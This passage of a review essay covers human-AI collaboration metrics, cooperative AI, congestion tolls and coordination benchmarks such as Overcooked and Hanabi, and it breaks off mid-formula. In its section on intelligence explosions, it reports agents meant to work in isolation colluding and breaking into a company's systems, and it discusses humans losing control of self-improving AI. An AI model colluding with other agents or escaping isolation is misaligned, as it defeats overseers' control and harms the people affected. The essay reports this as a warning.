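A system can serve one of these goals without serving another. A student who copies a perfect essay from a chatbot, for example, gets a good mark but learns nothing. Results depend on how people use a system as well as how good it is. Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which people used a language model for creative work either as a ghostwriter, which produced the main text, or as a sounding board, which commented on text they had written. The sounding board brought the quality of non-experts' work closer to that of experts. The ghostwriter made experts' work worse, because they anchored on its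 draft.

Control and understanding also take a lot of work to measure. Researchers in human-computer interaction have well-tested methods, such as questionnaires, trained observers and asking people to think aloud as they work, but none of these suits a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Developers would like to infer the same things from logs of what users click and type, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that someone must first check that such a signal measures what it is meant to. Otherwise a developer might train a system to make users feel in control when they aren't.

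### A test in a customer-support centre

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. Between the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, the company gave some of them an AI tool built on GPT-3, an early large language model. The tool read each conversation and suggested replies and relevant technical documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, and they could use, edit or ignore them.

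Agents received the tool at different times, partly because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how an agent's work changed after getting the tool with how other agents' work changed over the same period. After allowing for differences between agents, their length of service and the time of year, they estimated that the tool helped agents resolve 0.30 more problems an hour, a gain of 15%. Simply comparing agents with and without the tool would overstate the effect. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, almost 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it, but those who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0 before it arrived.

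Most of this came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most. They resolved 30% more problems an hour, and agents with two months' service and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' service and no tool. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. (Older accounts of the study give different figures because Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novices, in 2023.)

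Agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When a technical fault cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. This is better evidence of learning than a questionnaire would be, because nobody could use the tool during the fault. Other results suggest that agents' working lives improved too. Customers were politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents left.

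Managers chose who went to which training session, so they might have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by using the date when the first member of an agent's team got the tool, instead of the date when the agent got it. The effect on speed was almost the same, and the gain in problems resolved was larger. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, although its original control group was missing from the data.

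The evidence for uplift is therefore good, but only for one company and a model that is now very old. The study cannot show synergy, because nobody measured how the AI would have done alone. Results may differ at other companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved the interaction with customers but did not resolve more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

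The American study also suggests that augmenting workers may not be enough to avoid the Turing Trap. The tool's makers gave extra weight in training to conversations by the company's top performers, so that it would pick up skills those people used but couldn't describe. New agents gained because experienced agents' knowledge had moved into software that a company owns. By Brynjolfsson's own argument, this is how workers lose bargaining power. He and his co-authors acknowledge that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by seeking AI that replaces the agents. They had no data on wages or overall hiring, and the gains they found are compatible with either response.

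### Scoring the person and the AI together

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that if benchmarks steer research, researchers should change the benchmarks. It proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The organiser has to specify who the people are and how they may train, what the person and the system can see and do, and how to score the result.

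Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the result as a production function, the formula economists use to relate a factory's output to its machines and workers:

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the pair's performance, K is the amount of computing the AI may use and L is the number of minutes the person spends. In the earlier example, the person alone scores f(0, L) = 80, the AI alone scores f(K, 0) = 90 and the pair scores f(K, L) = 87.

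The formula can also be used to measure how much extra human time helps. Suppose the person in that example spent 30 minutes on the task, and that with 60 minutes the pair would score 92. If the person alone still scores below 90, synergy rises from −3 to +2, which means the person seemed to be a burden only because they had too little time. An experiment with a single time limit cannot detect this, and a company that relied on it might automate a job in which people would have improved the results if given more time.

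The Stanford Digital Economy Lab was still preparing its own centaur evaluations when it described the project, but other groups have started to build similar tests. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on problems designed to isolate the value of collaboration. Logs and participants' self-reports suggest that the most successful people reasoned with the AI about which approach to take, rather than only having it carry out instructions.

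*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model that does a job best is also the best at helping someone else do it. On seven tasks drawn from real work, each model either did the task itself or wrote guidance for a weaker model to use in doing it. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the job best was not the best at helping. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without guidance than with any other model's guidance, and only one model's guidance improved the weaker model's results on average.

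That is a serious problem for anyone who picks an assistant by how well it scores alone. But the "worker" in these tests was a language model, and a panel of language models judged the results. A person can ignore bad advice or ask what it means, so the figures may not apply to people.

Human trials are slow and costly, so it is tempting to use models in place of people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three tiers of testing: benchmarks that test models alone for quick screening, simulated users while a design is changing, and real people before a system goes into important use. They want to keep the solo tests, noting that self-driving cars need them. They also limit the role of simulated users, which probably underrepresent human fatigue, emotion and bias.

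A framework accepted by the journal *National Science Review* scores a person and a machine together on a single team utility, which combines task performance, mental alignment and human engagement. A developer who cared only about the user would want to include engagement, because it belongs to the person. Mental alignment, however, depends on how well the person and the machine fit together. A change could therefore raise team utility through better alignment even if the user's own results stayed the same, and to that extent the framework already measures a group. Because this group includes only one person, the framework does not need a rule for weighing different people's interests. It still needs weights for its three parts, and two designers who value engagement differently could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

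### Someone to serve, to ask and to hold responsible

The best reason to centre goals on the user is that it gives developers a specific person to design for. A developer who helps one person choose between medical treatments does not have to decide whose idea of a good life should prevail. If the developer is unsure whether the system helped, they can ask the user. The user may misjudge some things, such as how much they have learned, but they know whether the system pursued what they wanted.

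Goals centred on human performance also keep people accountable for the result. Shneiderman insists that computers are "not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", because he thinks designers do better when it is clear that people are responsible. If an office treats its software as a colleague, staff can blame the software when a payment goes to the wrong account. Treating it as a tool keeps responsibility with the people who chose and operated it, and an investigator can find out what each of them knew.

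Holding the user responsible works only if the user had real control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any human has time to react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. Blaming those traders would be as unfair as blaming a 737 MAX pilot for failing to override a system that was missing from the manual. Developers who want users to be responsible therefore have to give them the information, training and time that responsibility requires.

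It can also be unclear who the user is. In the customer-support centre, the agents used the tool, but their employer paid for it and set the targets. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting such targets made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The customers, who never saw the tool, wanted their software to work. The best agents became a little faster when they followed the tool's suggestions, but their conversations became a little worse, so the agents and the employer may have gained while the customers got worse support.

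## The case for improving the group

The makers of the customer-support tool built it for the agents, so the customers' interests came into the study only in passing. Someone who wanted to improve the whole group would ask whether some other arrangement would suit the agents, the employer and the customers better. That might be a new bonus scheme instead of a better tool. Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI researchers should put much more effort into problems of this kind.

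### Why study cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues think machine learning has focused too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess, which are rare among possible games. They support this with a count of citations, but at least 85% of machine learning's citations to multi-agent research were to work on other kinds of problems. The count therefore shows only that the field paid more attention to conflict than neighbouring fields did. The work on conflict also had wider uses. Researchers developed a technique called counterfactual regret minimization for poker, and others later used it to improve algorithms in mixed-motive settings. A better objection to focusing on chess is that a program can play it forever without meeting a situation in which both players could gain.

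Dafoe and colleagues also appeal to history. A person without inherited tools and skills, or a community to work with, cannot achieve much. Biologists describe the history of life as the formation of larger and larger cooperative structures, from genes that work together to insect colonies and human societies. Failures of cooperation can do great harm. Before COVID-19, governments had a lot to gain from pooling medical supplies and sharing data about outbreaks, but they prepared poorly, in part because any country might break such an agreement in a crisis. These examples are good evidence that cooperation matters, but weaker evidence that AI research can improve it. Dafoe and colleagues accept that global problems like pandemics will not be the field's first targets.

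Dafoe and colleagues' last reason is that earlier research is better, "all else equal", because conventions can be hard to change once they are established. Much cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols that people settled long ago. In some places drivers had a customary side of the road before any law required one, and once everyone keeps left, nobody gains by keeping right. If companies deploy millions of AI systems with poor conventions for dealing with one another, those conventions may be just as hard to change. But earlier may not be better if engineers fix a standard before they know what the systems need, since everyone could then be stuck with a poor one.

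### A hundred drivers and two roads

Suppose 100 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city every morning. Each has an AI assistant that chooses the route and serves only that driver. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 0.6 minutes for every driver on it, so it takes 30 minutes with 50 drivers and 60 minutes with all 100.

Road B never takes more than 60 minutes, so it is at least as quick as road A whatever the other drivers do. Every assistant therefore chooses B, and everyone's journey takes 60 minutes.

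If 50 drivers took each road instead, the average would be 45 minutes. The drivers on A would still need 60 minutes, so they would be no worse off, and the drivers on B would save half an hour. This is a Pareto improvement, and it is also the best possible average. With n drivers on B, the total time in minutes is

T(n) = 60 × (100 − n) + 0.6 × n²

which is smallest when n = 50.

However, any driver on A can save time by switching to B. With 51 drivers, B takes 30.6 minutes, so the driver who switches saves 29.4 minutes. The switch also delays each of the 50 drivers already on B by 0.6 minutes, a total of 30 minutes, but an assistant that serves only its own user ignores those delays. The saving from switching shrinks as more drivers switch, but it does not disappear until B is almost as slow as A.

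| Drivers on B | Time on B | Average time | Saving for one A driver who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 29.4 minutes |
| 75 | 45 minutes | 48.75 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 99 | 59.4 minutes | 59.4 minutes | none |
| 100 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | (nobody is on A) |

The problem is much older than AI. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces the two-road example to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 was probably the first to notice that drivers' free choices can waste time. Researchers now measure the waste with the "price of anarchy", which is the total travel time in the worst stable outcome divided by the lowest possible total travel time. In the two-road example, it is 60/45, or 4/3. In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 if each road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic and there are so many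 drivers that no single driver has much effect on traffic. If travel times can rise more steeply, the ratio has no fixed upper limit.

### Vertical and horizontal problems

Every assistant does exactly what its owner wants, so the designers have completely solved the vertical problem, between each person and their machine. Dafoe and colleagues describe such a pure common interest as an edge case among problems of cooperation. The designers have not addressed the horizontal problem, between the 100 owners. A better traffic forecast would not solve it, because the assistants are already choosing correctly for their users.

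An assistant could break the deadlock by sending its user down road A for the good of the others, but the user would lose up to half an hour and could switch the assistant off. Any solution has to give every principal a reason to accept it, which is why Dafoe and colleagues want more research on bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. They think these subjects get too little attention in alignment research because it concentrates on getting a machine to do what one principal intends. They also expect people to cooperate increasingly through their machines, for example when self-driving cars arrange among themselves who goes first.

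The company that makes an assistant has the individual perspective. It has to choose well for one driver, given how others are likely to respond, and the best choice is B. The city that both roads lead to has the planner perspective, from which the best outcome is 50 drivers on each road. Planners usually study which patterns of behaviour are stable and what might shift a population from one to another, an approach that Dafoe and colleagues compare to statistical physics.

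Both perspectives are necessary. A city will write bad rules if it ignores how drivers respond to them, and an assistant cannot propose a better arrangement to the others if its designers never considered what the whole group could gain. Dafoe and colleagues cite Dag Hammarskjöld, the former UN Secretary-General, who thought that people working in international relations should speak for the world as well as for their own nations.

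The planner still has to decide who drives on road A. If the same 50 people do it every day, they gain nothing while their neighbours get home half an hour earlier. If everyone takes turns, each driver averages 45 minutes. The total is the same in both cases, so adding up minutes gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide what groups need to cooperate into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate each with a simple game in which it is what the players lack, and the road example shows how much each one helps.

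**Understanding** means taking proper account of the consequences of actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. For example, two researchers are each choosing a problem to work on. The first cares only about problem C and would like a partner. The second is happy to work on C or D, but only with a partner. If the second researcher doesn't know what the first prefers, they may end up working on different problems, which neither wants. Knowing this preference is enough for the second researcher to choose C too.

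Self-driving cars have had the same difficulty with people. Dafoe and colleagues report that cars which did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, whose behavior can be as subtle as inching forward at a junction. A car that cannot interpret this movement may wait too long or pull out at the wrong moment.

On the two roads, understanding the other drivers better cannot change anyone's decision, because road B is the best choice for each driver whatever the others do. It might even do harm. If the drivers had settled into an even split through habit, an assistant that could predict this accurately would also find that its user could save 29.4 minutes by switching from road A to road B.

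**Communication** is enough when people want the same outcome but are unsure what the others will do. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter does worst by going after it alone. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, the other does best by hunting the stag too, so the speaker also does best by keeping their word.

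When a police officer waves a self-driving car through a junction, the officer and the passengers both want the car to get through safely. The only difficulty is whether the car can interpret the wave. This requires what Dafoe and colleagues call common ground, the background knowledge that makes a signal mean the same thing to both parties. Scuba divers use a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, but a car in a city may have to interpret gestures that nobody has standardised.

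The 100 assistants could agree within a second which 50 users should take road A. But everyone knows that a user who has promised to take A still saves 29.4 minutes by taking B. The hunter's announcement in Stag Hunt gives both hunters a reason to stick to it, whereas on the roads, each A driver gains more by breaking the agreement as more people trust it.

**Commitment** means changing one's own options or incentives so that a promise becomes worth keeping. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates helps because the other player can no longer gain by defecting. The promise has to be conditional, since the other player could exploit an unconditional one.

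Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if they could be trusted not to take the space. If one of those cars were self-driving, its maker could program it never to take a space that someone else was waiting for. Hardware that outsiders can check might make this promise more believable than a wave from a human driver.

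Binding promises would also help somewhat in the two-road example. Suppose ten drivers sign a contract to take turns, so that five of them use road A each day. Road B then takes 57 minutes. The ten who signed average 58.5 minutes, saving 1.5 minutes each, while the 90 who did not sign save 3 minutes each. The contract is unlikely to spread because drivers gain twice as much by staying out of it.

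The drivers could remove this temptation by agreeing that the contract takes effect only when all 100 have signed. Anyone who refused would then leave everyone, including themselves, with a drive of 60 minutes instead of 45. Requiring every signature stops people from staying out, but it also gives each driver a veto. American states have tried a less demanding version, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which a state promises all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

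**Institutions** are the norms, rules and organisations that shape how members of a group behave. Dafoe and colleagues include both informal customs and legal systems. An institution can support the other three capabilities, and it can also change the payoffs of the game, which is what the drivers need.

One such change is a toll on road B. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines Pigou's toll as the number of drivers on a road in the best outcome, multiplied by the time that each additional driver adds. For road B this is 50 × 0.6, or 30 minutes, so the city should charge whatever 30 minutes is worth to a driver. With 50 drivers on B, the 30-minute drive plus the toll is equivalent to 60 minutes, the same as road A. For a 51st driver, the total would be 60.6 minutes, so nobody on A wants to switch.

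But the drivers are no better off yet. Those on B have saved 30 minutes but paid 30 minutes' worth of money, and those on A have gained nothing. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) points out that such tolls don't lower users' costs unless they get the money back. The tolls come to 1,500 minutes' worth a day. If the city shares this equally, each driver gets back 15 minutes' worth, and everyone's cost falls from 60 minutes' worth to 45. This assumes that a minute is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, richer drivers will tend to pay for the fast road, and the city has to consider whether the refund makes up for that.

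The city also has to know how many drivers to expect. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) warns that Pigou's method of pricing by marginal cost relies on exact knowledge of demand. Suppose the city expects 25 drivers and sets a toll worth 15 minutes, but all 100 turn up. Then 75 drivers will take road B, and the average journey will take 48.75 minutes. In this small network, a toll worth 30 minutes would have worked for either 25 or 100 drivers, but a city with thousands of roads cannot count on finding such a simple solution.

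Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could lead drivers to a better traffic pattern while giving each of them a reason to keep using it. If the app told people when to take road A, a user could ignore it and take B, the faster road. The app could deny these users their next turn on B, but they could take it anyway. A toll avoids this problem because it also applies to drivers who don't use the app.

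AI systems might also help design the institutions. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what a set of rules should achieve and leave an AI system to work out the rest. They recognise that such rules might perform better but be harder to understand, and that people may value a simple voting system partly because they can see how it works. Drivers might reasonably object to a toll that changes every minute for reasons nobody can explain, even if it shortens their trips.

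Commuters make the same choice every day, but custom would probably be a poor substitute for a toll. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can sustain cooperation by answering each defection with another. This works much less well with 100 drivers, because a driver on road A who punishes a cheat by moving to road B slows down the honest drivers on B just as much as the cheat. The group needs some way to single out the offender, such as a record of who has skipped their turn. This example seems to support a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Dafoe and colleagues, that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

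### The three aims compared

The roads also make it easier to compare the three aims of AI research.

| Aim | What researchers score | Whose interests count | What failure looks like on the roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable agent | the agent's own results | those of whoever sets the agent's goal | the assistant picks the slower road |
| Better human performance | what the user achieves with the AI, including control and understanding | the user's | the user arrives no sooner, or loses any say over the route |
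| A more effective group | joint welfare, by a stated rule | those of everyone in the group | each driver gets the best available route and all of them need 60 minutes |

When everyone takes road B, the outcome fails only the last of these tests. Every assistant has chosen a road that is no slower than the alternative, so no driver could have done better by choosing differently.

A trial could even report a large benefit from assistants that make people worse off on average. Suppose that before the assistants arrive, 70 drivers use road B out of habit and 30 use road A. Road B takes 42 minutes, and the average journey takes 47.4. Researchers give an assistant to one of the drivers on A, who switches to B and arrives in 42.6 minutes. They correctly record a saving of 17.4 minutes. When all 100 drivers get the assistant, they all take B, and the average journey rises to 60 minutes. The 30 who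 used to take A have the same journey time as before, and the other 70 have each lost 18 minutes.

Many uses of AI help one person without hindering others. For example, an assistant that helps someone understand a medical diagnosis doesn't make it harder for anyone else to understand theirs. In such cases, uplift and joint welfare rise together, and the group perspective adds little. It matters when people's choices affect one another, as they do when people compete for the same road, job or buyer.

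### AI systems as markets

The statistician and machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan reaches a similar position from economics. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he objects to using human thought as the baseline for AI, because much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin. He argues that even a chatbot that appears to be one person is a product of writing by a vast number of people, and that comparing it to a culture makes as much sense as comparing it to a person. He thinks the systems now emerging are best compared to a market, in which search engines, chatbots and personal assistants are particular roles.

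Jordan thinks designers of such systems have to combine computing with statistics and economics. Statistics deals with the uncertainty that comes from seeing only a sample. Economics also deals with what other people know and have reasons to hide, which a bigger sample usually doesn't reveal. Someone selling a used car knows more about it than the buyer, however many other cars the buyer has inspected.

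Mechanism design, a branch of economics, addresses this problem. Game theory predicts the outcome of a game from its rules, whereas mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it. Pigou's toll is one example, although setting it requires only traffic figures. The task is harder when the designer must get people to act on knowledge they would prefer to keep to themselves.

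Jordan describes one such case, from work he did with Stephen Bates and others. A marketplace tests products before selling them, but its tests are sometimes wrong. The suppliers may know which of their products are bad, but they have no reason to say so, because a bad product that passes the tests is profitable. The solution is to offer suppliers a contract under which they can expect no profit from submitting a bad product.

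Suppose a supplier pays £10 to enter a product, and the marketplace pays £200 if the product passes. A bad product passes 5% of the time, so it earns £10 on average, which only covers the fee. A good product passes 80% of the time, so it earns £160 on average. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to submit good products and nothing to gain from submitting bad ones, even though they never have to tell the marketplace which are which.

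Each pound staked on a bad product returns £1 on average. This makes the return per pound an e-value, the statistical term for a quantity whose average cannot exceed 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the product is bad. Bates and colleagues proved that contracts of this kind remove the incentive to cheat if and only if their options are e-values. A tool for weighing evidence can therefore also solve a problem of conflicting interests.

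Jordan also gives an example from business. Music-streaming services connect musicians with listeners, but the musicians have little market power. The company United Masters adds brands, which need songs for their products and advertising. Machine-learning models match each brand with a suitable song, and the musician gets paid when the brand uses it. More than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, according to Jordan, who sits on the company's board and advised on the design of the market. The sign-ups show that musicians were willing to join, but a claim about joint welfare would need evidence of how much they earn and whether listeners and other musicians are better off.

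Jordan writes that people's goals are "to be understood and respected, not designed". Dafoe and colleagues also take preferences as given, but Jordan relies more on prices and contracts and less on making individual agents better at cooperating. He expects markets based on machine learning to grow mainly from the bottom up, though still under some control. The example of the two roads suggests a limit to this bottom-up growth. Drivers on road B delay one another, but no market in delays will appear unless someone has the authority to charge for using the road.

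### Intelligence as a property of groups

A stronger claim is that intelligence was social all along. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. They reject the idea that AI will culminate in a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity, calling it "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what previous ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep accounts of grain without understanding what the accounts did for the whole economy.

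Evans and colleagues found their most direct evidence about AI inside individual models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the researchers report that in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B these steps resemble a conversation between speakers with different views who question and check one another. When the researchers encouraged this style, they found that it accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the behavior increased when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

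This finding also supports the opposite side. If a kind of debate emerges when developers reward accuracy alone, then Sutton's general methods can produce at least one social-looking skill as a by-product. The finding also provides little evidence about horizontal problems, because the voices in such a debate all contribute to the same answer, and none has its own principal or anything to gain by deceiving the others.

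The more useful part of the argument is about institutions. The usual way to align a language model is to have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a juror may do, whoever fills those roles. AI agents and people could fill similar roles, with rules about what each may do and who checks it. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

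Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into building these institutions as into building agents. But they propose a programme without testing it, and courtrooms rely on much more than roles. A corrupt judge can ruin a trial while following the formal procedure. So institutions probably make a group less dependent on its members' good behaviour, but they don't remove the need for it.

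Other researchers think an intelligence explosion could come from AI systems that automate AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do more research. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, called r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries, and slows if r is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held back research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

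The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's computers could run an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, so they don't assume a single mind. Among the obstacles they list is that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or find valuable work hard to divide. How well such a workforce organised itself could therefore affect how fast it progressed. Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the founding paper of Cooperative AI, also signed Chan and colleagues' paper.

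They disagree about policy. Evans and colleagues worry that governments will try to prevent a technology that may never exist. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to constrain an explosion, because people could lose control of the systems involved. Chan and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the company's systems. The agents were able to cooperate with one another, but the people whose interests they damaged had no part in the arrangement. This is one reason that skill at cooperation can do harm, as it can when companies collude on prices.

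### Is it only a new name?

Researchers in multi-agent systems could fairly ask what is new here. In 1997, Kraus was already writing about agents with conflicting interests. Economists have studied voting rules, auctions and contracts for much longer, and Pigou's toll is more than a century old. Dafoe and colleagues list multi-agent research, game theory, human-machine interaction and social platforms among the areas their field draws on. Jordan also says that researchers in several of these areas will recognise that he is promoting their work.

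Dafoe and colleagues reply that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive. Calling biology applied chemistry is not very informative, because biologists ask different questions. They think that work on cooperation lacks a common goal, a shared vocabulary and enough contact between researchers. Cooperative AI focuses on situations in which everyone could gain, whereas a multi-agent researcher can work only on two-player games of pure conflict. It also includes tools for people, such as translation software, that involve only one AI system or no AI agents.

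This answers the charge that the field has no subject of its own, but the field could still fail to produce new discoveries. The $15 million that launched the Cooperative AI Foundation shows that a funder found the idea promising, but not that the new conversations led to discoveries the old ones would have missed. The use of a poker technique in mixed-motive games is the kind of transfer that Dafoe and colleagues hope for, but it happened before the field had a name.

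AI changes some of the old problems, even when their solutions are familiar. Pigou's drivers chose their roads one at a time, partly from habit and with imperfect knowledge, and this could leave some of them on road A, to the group's accidental benefit. Assistants that optimise for each user could remove that benefit with a single software update. The same assistants could also negotiate and carry out a contract between 100 drivers who would never have met to discuss it. Economists can calculate the right toll without help from AI researchers, but someone still has to find out how to build assistants that make and keep such agreements, and whether people will let them.

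## Does a more capable agent make a better partner?

An assistant that makes agreements for its owner will have to deal with unfamiliar people and programs. Conflicting interests make this harder, so researchers have mostly started with common-interest situations, usually games in which both players share one score. If capability alone made an agent a good partner, more capable agents should be better partners in these situations.

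### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers who cannot talk each pull one of ten identical levers. They get a point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. Neither has any reason to favour a particular lever, so they can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten.

Suppose a developer trains an agent for this game by self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. At first the copies pick levers at random, and by luck they match on lever 7 slightly more often than on the others. The reward for matching makes them increasingly likely to pull lever 7, until they pull nothing else. A second developer runs the same program from a different random start and gets an agent that always pulls lever 3. Each agent gets a perfect score with its own copy, but the two score zero together, and a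 person who plays with either will usually score zero too.

The agents lack information about their partner's habits, which they cannot get by playing with copies of themselves. More training would not help, since both agents already have the highest possible score. Greater intelligence would not help either, because the rules do not indicate which lever a stranger will pull.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games to explain why self-play worked so well in competitive games like chess and Go but can fail in cooperative ones. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst its opponent can do and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner's best move and expects 8 points, but both get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.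 Unexpected play by an opponent can only help an agent that has prepared for the worst, while unexpected play by a partner can leave both players with much less than the agent planned for.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both earn the same reward for each soup served. The cooks can easily block each other's way or both start the same job.

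The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one program to imitate the players in half of the recordings, then trained an agent to cook with that imitation. They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and with agents from a small population that had trained with one another. A second imitation, based on the other half, stood in for a human partner. The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in.

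Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with imitated people scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. If the agents were equally good, an overall advantage over self-play this large would turn up in about one in 100 such studies (p = 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the p-value rose to 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

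The failures were much like those in the lever example. In one ring-shaped kitchen, cooks can walk in either direction, but the self-play agents usually expected one direction at each stage of the job, so they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. People learned to work around these habits, which is probably why the differences were smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

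Carroll and colleagues considered another possible explanation for their result: the imitation helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations, not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave this explanation much more support in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, where they trained a good partner without any human recordings.

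In their method, fictitious co-play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved each one as a beginner, a half-trained player and an expert. They then froze these 96 players and trained a new agent to cook with all of them. Because the frozen players could not adapt, the new agent had to adapt to them.

| Training method | Practice partners | What the agent learns to handle |
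|---|---|---|
| Self-play | copies of itself | its own habits |
| Population play | 32 agents that learn together | a crowd that tends to drift towards the same habits |
| Practice with a human model | an imitation of recorded players | the human habits in the recordings |
| Fictitious co-play | 32 separately trained agents at three levels of skill | different habits, and partners who play badly |

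In the final test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and earned ten cents for every dish served. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average, significantly more than teams with any of the other agents (p < 0.001). People also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.047). One participant said some other partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

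The agent benefited greatly from practising with weak players, whom a developer interested only in strength would have discarded. The agent and a stand-in for a human partner delivered 10.6 dishes a game when the agent had practised with both weak players and experts, but only 4.7 when it had practised with experts alone. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

Human data may still be useful despite this result. Strouse and colleagues built their human model from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model might have won. They also warn that a more complex game could require unrealistically many practice partners. Even a large population of partners may not cover a particular person's preferences. For example, an agent whose practice partners have only made onion soup may drop an onion into the pot of someone making tomato soup.

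Later work in Overcooked suggests that human habits are varied. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people followed several conventions, and the convention that self-play produces suited only half of the situations where conventions mattered. Only an agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recordings of people with programs that imitate them and found that the programs did not cover everything people do. Researchers who test an agent only with such programs may therefore overestimate how well it will work with people.

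### Good scores and good teammates in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Hints are limited, so good players make each one mean more than its literal content. This works only if the partner interprets the hint the same way. Hu and colleagues found two agents that interpreted the same colour hint differently. The first used it to mean "discard your first card", while the second understood it as "play your second card".

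Their remedy, other-play, changes the game the agent sees in training. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J:

max J(π₁, π₂)

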